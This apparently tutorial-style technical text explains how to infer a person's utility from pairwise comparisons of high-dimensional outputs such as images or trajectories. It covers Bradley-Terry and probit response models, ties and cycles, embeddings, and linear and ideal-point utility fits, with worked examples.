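# Inferring Human Utility from Pairwise Comparisons of High-Dimensional Outputs

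## Outputs, utilities and pairwise comparisons

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that estimates what a person values from the choices they make. In the high-dimensional version, the person sees two large objects, such as images, robot arm paths, or flow fields from an engineering simulator, and says which is better. After dozens or hundreds of these answers, a program has to predict how the person would judge new pairs accurately enough to guide a search for outputs they would like more than any seen so far.

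### The problem and its notation

The input x could be the settings of a design, the prompt for an image generator, or the parameters of a robot's controller. A simulator or generator f turns x into an output y = f(x), which is a long list of numbers. A person's utility for that output is u(y). Nobody observes u, and the data consist only of pairs of outputs and the person's choice from each pair. The aim is to find the x that maximizes u(f(x)). Feng, Lin and colleagues pose the problem this way in *Bayesian Optimization of High-dimensional Outputs with Human Feedback*, with a limited number of runs of f and a limited number of questions to the person.

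*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) had already defined the same target for shorter outputs, using one model for f and another for u. Keeping the models separate lets a person answer questions without waiting for the simulator. A simulation may run for hours, while a person can compare two stored or hypothetical outputs in seconds.

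We infer u from comparisons mainly because people can't write it down. Lin and colleagues note that decision-makers often fail to state how they would trade one outcome against another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Anyone can recognise the result, but it is far from clear how to express it as a function of the robot's sensor readings.

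We assume that a single number u(y) can represent how much a person prefers an output, and this assumption is well studied. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) gives two conditions that, for a finite set of outputs, guarantee a utility function that reproduces every choice. The preference must be asymmetric (nobody prefers A to B and also B to A) and negatively transitive (if A is not better than B, and B is not better than C, then A is not better than C). Real people violate these conditions, and *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) starts from the observation that the same observer, shown the same pair twice, may answer differently. The usual solution is to keep u and add noise through a response model, which is an assumed probability of each answer given the utilities of the two outputs.

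Pairwise comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the utility scale, even with unlimited answers. Adding ten to the utility of every output leaves the difference between any two outputs unchanged, so the predicted answers don't change either. Thurstone therefore treated the zero point of his scale as arbitrary and chose one specimen as the origin. The choice of zero point doesn't affect which output is best, but it matters when judging whether the best output is any good.

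### Pairs versus scores

In principle, a score can carry more information than a pairwise comparison. Rating an image from 0 to 100 means choosing among about a hundred values, while saying which of two images is better gives at most one bit of information. Sorting a set of scores also gives all the pairwise comparisons between the scored images.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this argument on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*. They set seven tasks, each for 100 people, and randomly assigned each person to give either numbers or comparisons. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups. Direct comparisons had fewer errors in all seven tasks. People who compared the areas of circles erred on 6% of pairs, against 18% for pairs reconstructed from numerical estimates.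 For distances between cities, the error rates were 17% and 46%. Comparing was also faster, with a median of 84 seconds against 305 for the city distances. These times are for the whole task, and each comparison covers two items. The sorting argument fails, apparently because people do not compare two things by first scoring each.

Most of these tasks had right answers, however, whereas preferences do not. The two tasks closest to taste were rating advertising taglines and judging how relevant images were to a search. Shah and colleagues had no correct answers for these, so they measured disagreement instead. The advantage was modest, with disagreement of 29% against 31% for the taglines and 22% against 27% for relevance. People with different tastes will disagree however the question is asked, so these two results are weak evidence either way.

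Shah and colleagues also compared the two methods in theory. With either kind of answer, the best achievable squared error is inversely proportional to the number of answers and rises with the variance of the noise. Comparisons are therefore more accurate when their noise is low enough. The constants in the bounds for comparisons are too far apart to determine how low that is, so the practical advice is to collect a few answers of each kind on items whose true values are known and measure the noise.

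The other argument for pairwise comparisons is that they don't require people to agree on a scale. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), people need careful training before they attach the same number to the same quality, and even then their scales still vary from person to person and from day to day. Christiano and colleagues, who showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, got an answer every three to five seconds on average, and found comparisons easier to give than scores in some domains. The broader claim that comparisons are easier in general is often accepted without evidence, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes it as an assumption behind their popularity.

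Unlike a pairwise comparison, a score can show how good an output is on its own. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, points out that a poor method will beat a very poor one by a wide margin in pairwise comparisons, so a wide margin does not show that a method is good. A score can also show how much better one output is than another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) explain why this matters in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Suppose one language model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another improves the spelling on two. The second model wins two comparisons to one, even though the medical correction matters more. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only comparisons of responses to the same prompt can always select the model a person would prefer overall. They propose asking how much the person would pay for the improvement.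 They collected over 25,000 such judgements, and their labellers reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone, although this test favours the first model because it was trained on the kind of data being predicted.

How much this objection matters depends on the task. If the person wants the single best output from one pool, the order of the outputs is enough, because any utility function with the right order is highest for the same output. If one controller must work on many terrains, or one model must answer many prompts, choosing it means weighing gains on some against losses on others, so the sizes of those gains and losses matter.

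Some methods fall between plain comparisons and ratings. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses graded comparisons, in which the person also says whether the chosen item is slightly or significantly better. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, use thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings early, to separate the good items roughly from the bad, and comparisons later, to rank the close contenders. They study shortlisting, for example of job applicants, rather than searching through images, but the same approach applies to both. For a single pool of outputs, pairwise comparisons seem the sensible default, with an occasional rating to check whether the leading output is acceptable at all.

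### One bit against thousands of coordinates

A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 numbers. Suppose that u is a weighted sum of the pixels, which is as simple as possible but a very poor model of how people judge pictures. It still has 4,096 unknown weights. The answer "A is better than B" gives information about the weights only through the difference between the two images, by making it likely that the weighted sum of the pixel differences (A minus B) is positive. A hundred answers supply a hundred difference images, which leaves at least 3,996 independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the predicted probability of any of those answers. The data give no information about the weights in those directions, so the program's assumptions about them (usually that the weights are small) determine its predictions.

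If five numbers describe each image well enough, we only need to estimate five weights from the same hundred answers, which looks manageable.

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) gives a theoretical version of this gain. Ranking 100 objects with no known structure takes at least 525 yes-or-no answers, because there are 100! possible orders and log₂(100!) is about 525. If the n objects sit in a d-dimensional space and the ranking follows distances in that space, a typical ranking takes on the order of d log n comparisons, as long as each pair is chosen using the earlier answers. Picking pairs at random takes nearly all of the comparisons, of which there are 4,950 for 100 objects. The result shows why a short description of the objects is useful, but it is not a reliable estimate of how many comparisons a search needs, because it assumes error-free answers and covers the complete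 ranking, while a search needs only the top.

### Embeddings, and the models built on them

Such a short description is called an embedding. It is a list z of perhaps two to fifty numbers that stands for the output y. An encoder computes z from y, and a decoder turns z back into a full-size output. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together, usually as neural networks, so that each decoded output resembles its original. Autoencoders are attractive largely because this training needs no human answers, so it can use thousands of simulator outputs that nobody ever looks at.

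Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest and simplest method of this kind. It subtracts the average output, finds the pattern along which the outputs vary most, then the pattern at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. The embedding records how much of each of the first few patterns an output contains. Decoding adds those amounts of the patterns back to the average.

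A model of the utility takes the embedding as input. A common choice is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. Before any answers, it gives weight to many possible utility functions, mostly smooth ones, so outputs with similar embeddings tend to have similar utilities. Each answer shifts weight towards the functions that agree with it. The weighted average of the functions at a point is the predicted utility there, and their spread is the uncertainty. Benavoli and Azzimonti value Gaussian processes for modelling preferences partly because they quantify this uncertainty and partly because they don't require the utility to be linear.

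Bayesian optimisation uses this uncertainty to search for the best input with few trials. It fits a probabilistic model to the trials so far, uses the model to pick the most promising input (because its predicted value is high or because little is known about it), runs the trial, and fits the model again. When a person compares the outputs, the method must pick both the next input to simulate and the next pair to show.

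### The cup and the background

For example, a rendering program might produce images of a small cup against a plain background. The brightness of the background varies a great deal, which changes almost every pixel. The tilt of the cup varies only slightly and changes the few pixels around the cup. The person comparing the images cares only about the tilt.

The person clearly prefers some tilts to others and is indifferent to brightness, but changing an image's brightness alters its list of numbers far more than changing its tilt does. A one-number embedding built to make decoded images resemble the originals would therefore encode brightness rather than tilt.

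This case is artificial, but *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) describes the same pattern in text. A person's preference among statements on a topic depends on a few directions of the embedding that encode stance, while the many other directions encode things like wording. The usual similarity score weights all directions equally, so it can place a statement with the opposite stance but familiar wording closer to a person's own view than one that agrees in different words.

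### A short history

In 1927 Thurstone showed how to place handwriting specimens or children's drawings on a scale, using only the proportion of times that judges preferred one to another. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a closely related model in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) traces his interest to taste tests, where there is no natural measuring scale and the senses tire quickly. He credits Ernst Zermelo with the same model for chess in 1929. In one of the 1952 examples, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. One judge chose the first diet's roast once in ten comparisons and the other chose it seven times in ten, and pooling their results hid most of the difference between the diets. In their basic form, these models give each item its own number, so they cannot predict anything about an item that nobody has compared. *Preference Learning with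 Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) made the utility a function of the item's features, with a Gaussian process as the prior, so it could predict choices between new items. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with deep neural networks and trained simulated robots on 700 human comparisons per task.

### The order of the work

The first step is to choose a response model, which relates answers to the utility numerically, and the second is to fit the utility to the answers. Both steps require a list of numbers for each output, so the next step is to choose an embedding. A ready-made embedding can be used if it keeps the information the person uses to judge outputs. If it doesn't, the embedding and the utility should be trained together. Trajectories and videos need extra care because a single answer covers many moments. When there are few answers, choosing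 the pairs well and using other people's answers can help in learning the utility. The learned utility must then pass a test on comparisons that were not used to fit it before any optimiser uses it.

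## Choosing a model of how people answer comparisons

The usual response models follow Thurstone and derive the probability of each answer from the utility gap between the two outputs. In these models, a person perceives an output's utility plus random noise each time they look at it, and they pick whichever output seems better at that moment.

### From noise to probabilities

Suppose outputs A and B have utilities a and b. The person perceives these as a + e₁ and b + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are noise, and picks A if a + e₁ is larger. The probability of choosing A is therefore the probability that e₂ − e₁ is less than a − b. To calculate it, we have to assume a distribution for the noise.

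If the noise terms are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their difference is normal with variance 2σ². This gives the simplest case of Thurstone's model, which statisticians now call the probit model:

P(A over B) = Φ((a − b) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The Bradley-Terry model comes from Gumbel noise, which has a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a standard Gumbel variable falls below t is exp(−e^(−t)). If the person perceives A's utility as t, B's perceived utility falls below it with probability exp(−e^(b − t)). Averaging this over the possible values of t, which have density e^(a − t) exp(−e^(a − t)), gives

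P(A over B) = ∫ e^(a − t) exp(−(e^a + e^b) e^(−t)) dt = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

The last expression is the logistic function of the utility gap. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of A by about 2.7. Comparisons of trajectories use the same formula, with a further assumption about how people weigh the moments of a clip.

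The Bradley-Terry and probit models are very hard to tell apart, because with the right scale for the normal noise, their probabilities differ by less than one percentage point at every gap. The relative difference is larger for lopsided pairs. At a gap of 6, Bradley-Terry predicts that the person picks the worse output about once in 400 answers, while the matching probit model predicts about once in 4,700. An accidental wrong answer on an easy pair therefore distorts a probit fit more. Otherwise the choice is mostly a matter of convenience. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that combining a Gaussian process with the probit model gives an exact formula for the updated distribution over utilities, which the logistic model lacks.

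### What the answers can identify

If a person never made errors, their answers would show only the order of the outputs, and any increasing transformation of the utility would fit equally well. Noise makes the utility gaps between outputs measurable, because a person who picks A over B 95% of the time must see a larger gap relative to their noise than one who picks A 60% of the time. We can't recover the gap's absolute size, because someone with a gap of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 1 answers exactly like someone with a gap of 10 and a standard deviation of 10.

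The program must therefore set one of the scales by assumption. In their probit model, Benavoli and Azzimonti set the noise to 1 and estimate how widely the utility varies. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Päiväkumpu and colleagues, 2025) fixes both the noise and the prior variance of the utility. Fixing one would be enough to remove the ambiguity, and fixing both assumes in advance roughly how consistent the person is. With thirty answers there may be little alternative, but with several hundred the program can estimate that consistency from the data.

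The other ambiguity is the added constant, and it causes more trouble when comparisons come in separate groups. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026), nine healthy adults judged settings of an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that assists a joint. Six wore an ankle device on a treadmill and six wore an elbow device while lifting weights, with three doing both. In the ankle study, each person tried 101 combinations of torque and timing at each of three walking speeds and compared each setting with the previous one, but nobody compared settings at different speeds.

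If people only compare settings at the same speed, we could add 5 to the utility of every setting at the fastest speed without changing the probability of any answer. We can learn from the data which setting a person likes best at each speed, but not whether they would rather walk fast with a mediocre setting or slowly with an excellent one. The same is true of an image generator if people only compare images made from the same prompt. A Gaussian process fitted to such data will still estimate the difference in utility between two contexts, but the estimate is misleading because it depends on the prior and answers within a context can't correct it. If the search has to choose between contexts, the person must answer some comparisons across them.

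The shape of the preferences can carry over between contexts. Baek and colleagues used a Gaussian process that takes both the setting and the context as inputs, so that a setting's utility at one speed helps predict its utility at similar speeds. They compared this with fitting each context separately, using five trials per context, and measured how well each estimate correlated with a model fitted to all of the person's data. Sharing information across contexts raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.72 for the ankle and from 0.48 to 0.53 for the elbow.

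Those reference models are also estimates, so predicting unseen answers is a better test. The preference loss on these answers is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. Sharing reduced this loss by 0.040 for the ankle and 0.013 for the elbow. These gains are small, and the elbow model's loss of 1.006 was barely better than the 1.099 from giving equal probability to the three possible answers (A, B or a tie). In simulations, sharing helped when preferences changed smoothly between contexts and hurt about as much when they were unrelated. Sharing is worth using when the contexts are similar and each has only a few answers.

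### When the Bradley-Terry model fits

Bradley-Terry makes a testable prediction about triples. If a person picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, both utility gaps are 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and the model predicts that the person will pick A over C 88% of the time. Someone who picks A over C only 73% of the time still has a consistent ranking, but no Bradley-Terry model fits their answers.

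*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the general condition that the odds of choosing A over B must equal h(A)/h(B), where h is some positive function of a single output. The utility is then the logarithm of h.

Pukdee and colleagues also connect this condition to the way a dataset is made. If winners come from one distribution and losers come independently from another, the choice probabilities fit Bradley-Terry, and an output's utility is the log of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser. Conversely, any choice probabilities that fit the model could have come from such a process. The result is most useful when someone creates the winners and losers. If a designer retouches an image and records the new version as the winner, the winner depends on the loser, and Pukdee and colleagues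 warn that the model may not fit. When a person judges pairs that someone else has chosen, testing triples is a more direct check of the model.

### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

Fitting usually means choosing the utilities that minimize the preference loss. Suppose that a person picks A from some pair with true probability p, and the model predicts q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is

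p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero only if q equals p. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimizing the expected preference loss is the same as minimizing the average of this divergence over the pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears. If some Bradley-Terry model gives the true probabilities, fitting recovers them given enough data. Otherwise, it gives the nearest Bradley-Terry model, and which model is nearest depends on the pairs the person saw.

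For example, suppose a person sees three pairs equally often and picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. At the best fit, each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 40% of those with C, so it wins half overall, as do B and C. Equal utilities reproduce these totals, so the best fit gives all three outputs the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair, as it would for a person who chose by tossing a coin.

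Now suppose the person sees the pair A and B eight times as often as each of the other pairs. The best fit ranks A first, C second and B third. It predicts that A beats C 54% of the time, but C actually beats A 60% of the time. The person's preferences haven't changed, so the ranking comes entirely from how often each pair is shown.

More data doesn't solve this problem. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices from a Bradley-Terry model, then added cycles in a way that left the nearest Bradley-Terry model unchanged. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points without the cycles, and from 10.2 to 6.6 with them. The estimated utilities approached the same values in both cases.

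### How margin and connectivity affect the data needed

When the model is right, the number of comparisons needed depends largely on two quantities, one of which is the margin, the true utility gap between two outputs. A model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap, so rough estimates are enough when the margin is large.

Connectivity measures how well the pairs shown determine the utilities of other outputs. For two candidate utility functions, we compute the average squared difference between the utility gaps they predict on the pairs shown. We then divide this by the variance of the difference between the two functions over the outputs we care about. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio for any two candidates. If it is close to zero, two candidates can predict almost the same gaps on the pairs shown and still disagree about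 other outputs.

If each output has its own utility, connectivity is zero whenever the outputs fall into groups that the person never compares with each other, as with the walking speeds. If the utility is a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, connectivity is zero when some combination of those numbers is always the same for both outputs in a pair. In the cup example, if both images in every pair show the same tilt, we can't learn how much the person cares about tilt, however many answers we collect.

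Pukdee and colleagues combine the two quantities in a guarantee about pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs that the learned utility orders correctly. For any gap k, the accuracy is at least

(share of test pairs with a true gap of k or more) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity),

where D is a constant. The complexity term is larger for more flexible models and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Taken literally, halving all the gaps would require sixteen times as many comparisons. But this is a worst-case guarantee, and it is a better guide to what helps than to how many answers to collect.

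Their simulations, with 16 items, mostly agree with the theory. Spacing the true utilities evenly without changing their order improved accuracy, especially when there were few comparisons. Choosing losers that were nearly all very good or nearly all very bad reduced both connectivity and accuracy. But high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, and deliberately increasing it helped only when the margins were already large.

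They also tried real data, fitting a linear utility to a language model's embeddings of text. They used 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets of preferences between responses. All the test pairs came from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, and a separate AI model supplied the answers.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
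| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the first two datasets despite its smaller margins, plausibly because its connectivity was higher. I would not put much weight on the rest of the pattern, since four datasets are too few to separate the effects of two measures. UltraFeedback may have done best simply because its training pairs resembled the test pairs, and HH-RLHF was no more accurate than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having higher values on both measures.

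Connectivity is still a useful check because, for a linear utility, it depends only on the embeddings of the pairs, so we can calculate it for a planned set of questions before anybody answers them. If it is poor for a linear model, it will be no better for a more flexible model that includes the linear one.

### Ties and differences too small to notice

The standard models can represent a person who can't tell two outputs apart, since they predict a coin toss when the utility gap is zero, but they don't allow the answer "about the same". Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a model by Duncan Luce in which a person prefers A only if its utility exceeds B's by more than a threshold, called the just-noticeable difference. Under this model, a person might notice no difference between rooms at 19 and 20 degrees, or between rooms at 20 and 21, yet clearly prefer 21 to 19.

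The threshold model can include normal noise in the perceived gap. With threshold γ and noise standard deviation s, the person picks A with probability Φ((a − b − γ)/s), picks B with probability Φ((b − a − γ)/s), and otherwise reports a tie. Baek and colleagues used this model with γ = 0.15 and s = 0.20. With these values, a person reports a tie 55% of the time when two settings are equally good, but only 4% of the time when the gap is 0.5.

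Discarding the ties and fitting an ordinary model to the remaining answers exaggerates the gaps. With the same values and a gap of 0.15, the person picks A 50% of the time, picks B 7% of the time and reports a tie otherwise. Once the ties are discarded, A accounts for 88% of the remaining answers. If the person had to choose every time, they would pick A only 77% of the time.

Erarslan and colleagues tested whether estimating the threshold from the answers helps. They simulated people whose utilities followed seven standard test functions, with ties on between 10% and 34% of random pairs. After 30 rounds, on each of the seven functions, estimating the threshold rather than setting it to zero raised the share of random pairs ordered correctly by 4 to 9 percentage points. The method of Lin and colleagues found better outputs than the tie model when the simulated person never reported a tie,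 but the tie model did better once ties reached roughly 10%. These simulations favour the tie model because it generated the simulated answers.

They also used the method on a machine that makes plant-based meat. Three operators compared each new sample with the previous one while the program adjusted the temperature, water feed and screw speed. Each operator reported two to four ties in about 30 rounds. All three were satisfied with the final settings and couldn't improve on them in up to four attempts of their own. This is encouraging for the method as a whole, but no operator tried a version without the tie model, so we can't tell how much the tie model contributed.

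When many outputs look alike, as is likely late in a search, I think it makes sense to offer a tie button, and to model the ties once they make up about a tenth of the answers. With fewer ties, a forced choice and a standard model are simpler and probably just as good.

A tie doesn't always mean that the two utilities are close. Erarslan and colleagues mention that operators struggle to choose between two samples that are poor in different ways. Benavoli and Azzimonti handle such conflicts with several utility functions, one for each quality, and assume that a person states a preference only if one output is better on all of them. Estimating several functions takes more data than estimating one, so this seems worthwhile only if people often report such conflicts.

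### Errors that repeat and preferences that drift

The standard models assume new noise for every answer, but some errors stay with an output. A simulator with random elements might produce one unusually bad picture of a good design, which will then lose every comparison it appears in. Suppose A, B and C are equally good. With new noise each time, A beats both of the others with probability 1/4. If each output keeps the same noise, that probability rises to 1/3, because A wins both comparisons whenever its noise is the highest of the three. A series of wins is then weaker evidence of quality than it would be under the standard models.

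Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated 80 comparisons among 16 room temperatures, giving each temperature its own persistent error. The ordinary probit model fitted the errors as if they were preferences and understated the uncertainty in its estimates. A model with a separate noise term for each temperature came closer to the true utility. The two models are equivalent if every output appears in only one comparison, so the extra term is useful when the same outputs recur in many pairs.

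A person's preferences can also change during a session. Baek and colleagues suspect that feeling a strong torque at the wrong moment made some people like strong torques less afterwards. Their elbow study can't separate the effects of exercise from the effects of testing order, because everyone did the conditions with less prior exercise first. They suggest giving older answers less weight, but they did not fit a model that does so.

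One way to model drift is to treat time as another input to the Gaussian process, much as was done for walking speed. Old answers then count for less, so the current estimate relies on fewer of them. To check whether drift is worth modeling, we can first repeat some pairs after a short delay and some early pairs at the end of the session, then compare how often the answers reverse. Some will reverse even without drift. Under Bradley-Terry, two answers to the same pair disagree 39% of the time at a gap of 1, and 21% of the time at a gap of 2. If the reversal rates are similar after short and long delays, there is little reason to model drift.

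This check doesn't work on answers that researchers have cleaned up. In the exoskeleton study, people also rated each setting as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable. If someone preferred the setting they had rated lower, they answered both questions again until their answers agreed, and the analysis used only the final versions. The data therefore understate how often people contradict themselves.

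### Response models that allow cycles

Noise alone produces many cycles. If three outputs are equally good and a person compares each pair once, the answers form a cycle 25% of the time. If each output is one unit of utility better than the next, this still happens 13% of the time under Bradley-Terry. A few cycles are therefore no reason to give up on a utility function. Pooling the answers of people who disagree can also create cycles, even if each person is consistent.

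Detecting a real cycle requires repeating the same comparisons many times. For the 60% cycle above, a standard test at the 5% significance level needs about 200 answers, all about the same three outputs, to detect the cycle four times out of five. A search that keeps showing new outputs will never collect that many answers about the same three.

If a person's preferences really are cyclic, we can replace the gap a − b with a function q(A, B) of both outputs. This function only has to change sign when the outputs are swapped, so that q(B, A) = −q(A, B). Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a Gaussian process with this property, which can reproduce the 60% cycle exactly. But it no longer gives us a utility to maximize. Every output in the cycle loses to one of the others, so the search needs a different goal, such as finding the output that wins most often against a random alternative.

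Leaving out the utility can also make predictions less accurate when the person does have one. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated a person with a utility for temperature and humidity and fitted several models to 130 comparisons. The model based on a utility predicted 95% of new answers correctly. A standard Gaussian process classifier and a small neural network, neither of which had to give consistent rankings, predicted 86% and 85% correctly. This shows how much correctly assuming consistency can improve predictions when data are scarce, although it is not a direct test of the model that allows cycles.

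They recommend looking for noise, differences too small to notice, or several competing utilities before concluding that a person's preferences are cyclic. This seems right for a search. A model that allows cycles is a better candidate when the aim is only to predict choices among a fixed set of outputs and there are many repeated comparisons. Even then, it should replace the utility model only if it has a lower preference loss on answers that neither model was fitted to.

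## Fitting a utility function to the answers

A response model turns utility gaps into probabilities, but it does not specify how utility depends on the output. To predict choices between new outputs, we have to assume a form for this dependence. Suppose an encoder maps each output to an embedding z, a list of d numbers. The usual choices for the utility u(z) are a linear function, a distance from a favourite point, a Gaussian process and a neural network.

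All four rank the outputs, so none can represent cyclic preferences.

### Linear utility

The simplest form gives each number in the embedding a weight:

u(z) = w · z = w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d.

The utility gap between A and B is then w · (z_A − z_B). Under Bradley-Terry, fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two embeddings, with no constant term.

A linear utility can't represent a preference for a middle amount of a feature. If z₁ is the tilt of a cup, more tilt is always better or always worse, so no weight fits a person who likes 20 degrees and dislikes both 0 and 40. A linear utility also can't represent a taste for tilt that depends on another feature. A search that maximises a linear utility will always end at the edge of the allowed range.

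A linear utility can be fitted with few answers. Suppose the numbers in the embedding z are independent with variance 1, the pairs are random, and the utility has a standard deviation of 1 across outputs. The person then picks the better output about 73% of the time. For embeddings with more than a few numbers, the standard large-sample formula for logistic regression implies that with five answers per weight, the fitted utility orders about 80% of new pairs the same way as the true utility. Ten answers per weight give about 85%, and twenty give about 89%. These figures are slightly too high when there are few answers. If the person is more consistent, fewer answers are needed.

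An ordinary fit gives only a single estimate of the weights. To also measure our uncertainty about them, we can start from a prior distribution over the weights and update it with each answer.

### One weight by hand

Suppose z is a single number, so u = wz, and w has a standard normal distribution before any answers. The person compares two outputs whose z values differ by 1 and picks the one with the larger z. Bradley-Terry gives this answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)). By Bayes' rule, the updated (posterior) density of w is proportional to

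e^(−w²/2) × 1/(1 + e^(−w)).

The most probable w is where the logarithm of this expression has zero slope, which happens when w = 1/(1 + e^w). At w = 0.40 the right-hand side is 0.401, so the most probable w is about 0.40.

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and curvature there. The curvature is 1 + p(1 − p), where the 1 comes from the prior and p is the probability of the observed answer at the peak. Here p is about 0.60, so the curvature is 1.24 and the approximate variance is 1/1.24, or 0.81.

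With four such answers, the peak is at about w = 1.04, the solution of w = 4/(1 + e^w). The curvature there is 1 + 4 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 1.77, so the variance is 0.56. The approximate probability that w is positive, meaning that the person prefers larger z, rises from 67% after one answer to 92% after four.

| Answers | Laplace mean | Laplace variance | Exact mean | Exact variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
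| 1 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 4, all the same | 1.04 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 0.59 |

Without the prior, the fitted w would grow without limit if all four answers agreed, because a larger w always makes them more probable. The same happens with any utility function flexible enough to reproduce every answer, so fits to small datasets need a prior or an equivalent penalty.

The uncertainty also changes the predictions. After one answer, the most probable w gives a 69% chance that the person will pick the output with the larger z when the two z values differ by 2. Averaging over all plausible values of w gives 63%. This is the better forecast because it accounts for the chance that w is close to zero or negative.

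### Ordering pairs and recovering weights

A linear utility can order every pair correctly and still have the wrong weights. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) assumes the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and treats ordering pairs and recovering weights as separate goals. It scores the ordering against the true utility rather than the person's noisy answers. This matters because noise limits how well any model can predict the answers. In the calculation above, even the true utility would predict only 73% of them.

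When answers contain no errors, ordering new pairs correctly is the easier goal. The number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights for any distribution of pairs, as long as the new pairs come from the same distribution as the old ones.

Recovering the weights can be impossible even with unlimited error-free answers. Ge and colleagues consider pairs in which one output is higher on every number in the embedding. Any non-negative weights predict that this output wins, so the answers can't be used to determine which weights are right. For example, if the more tilted cup in every pair also has the larger handle, a utility based only on tilt and one based only on handle size make identical predictions. But a search can vary tilt and handle size independently, and then one of these utilities will lead it to the wrong cup. Good predictions on pairs like the training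 pairs are therefore not enough for a search.

Noise in the answers helps us estimate the weights if we know its form, because it lets us measure the sizes of the utility gaps. With enough answers about the cups, we could then tell the two utilities apart if the ratio of the tilt difference to the handle difference varied across pairs. Ge and colleagues, extending an earlier result, show that the error in the weights shrinks like the square root of d/n, where n is the number of answers. This holds as long as the pairs differ in every direction of the embedding, which is the connectivity condition again.

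But noise makes ordering harder. If the outputs in a pair can be arbitrarily close in utility, the answers can be nearly random, and Ge and colleagues prove that no method can then guarantee an accurate ordering from a reasonable number of answers. An accurate ordering can again be guaranteed when the embeddings are well spread out, so that near-ties are rare. The negative result is less worrying for a search, because choosing the wrong output from a near-tie loses almost no utility.

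Ge and colleagues also prove that a program can recover the weights if it can construct its own pairs. Without noise, it repeatedly halves the possible range of each weight, so it needs few questions. With noise, it repeats each question and takes the majority answer. For five weights and a target error of 0.1, the program must detect a preference that shows up in only 51% of answers, which takes thousands of repeats per question. That is too many to ask of a person, so the result for noisy answers is mainly of theoretical interest.

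### Ideal-point utility

The ideal-point model assumes that utility falls with distance from a favourite point p:

u(z) = −c‖z − p‖²,

where ‖z − p‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance and c is a positive number that sets how quickly utility falls. Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, describe p as a hypothetical perfect item, and point out that too much of a feature can be as bad as too little. This form can represent the person who likes a 20-degree tilt.

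It is almost as easy to fit as a linear utility. If A and B have embeddings a and b, the utility gap is

2c p · (a − b) + c(‖b‖² − ‖a‖²),

which is linear in the d numbers 2cp and the single number c. Logistic regression with one extra column can therefore estimate it, subject to c being positive. Geometrically, an error-free answer tells us which side of a flat boundary p lies on, and the boundary is halfway between the two outputs.

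Massimino and Davenport prove that, with random pairs and no errors in the answers, the number of comparisons needed to locate p to within a distance ε is roughly proportional to d/ε. Halving ε therefore roughly doubles the number of comparisons. The outputs must also have a suitable spread. If they are all close to the centre, the boundaries pass near the centre too, and we can't tell how far p is from it. If they are too spread out, many boundaries miss the region where p could be.

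We can put a prior on p, as with the linear weights, to estimate our uncertainty about it. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (2019) uses a noisy version of this model and keeps a posterior distribution for the person's ideal point. There may be no real output exactly at that point, so a search still has to check what the generator can make near it.

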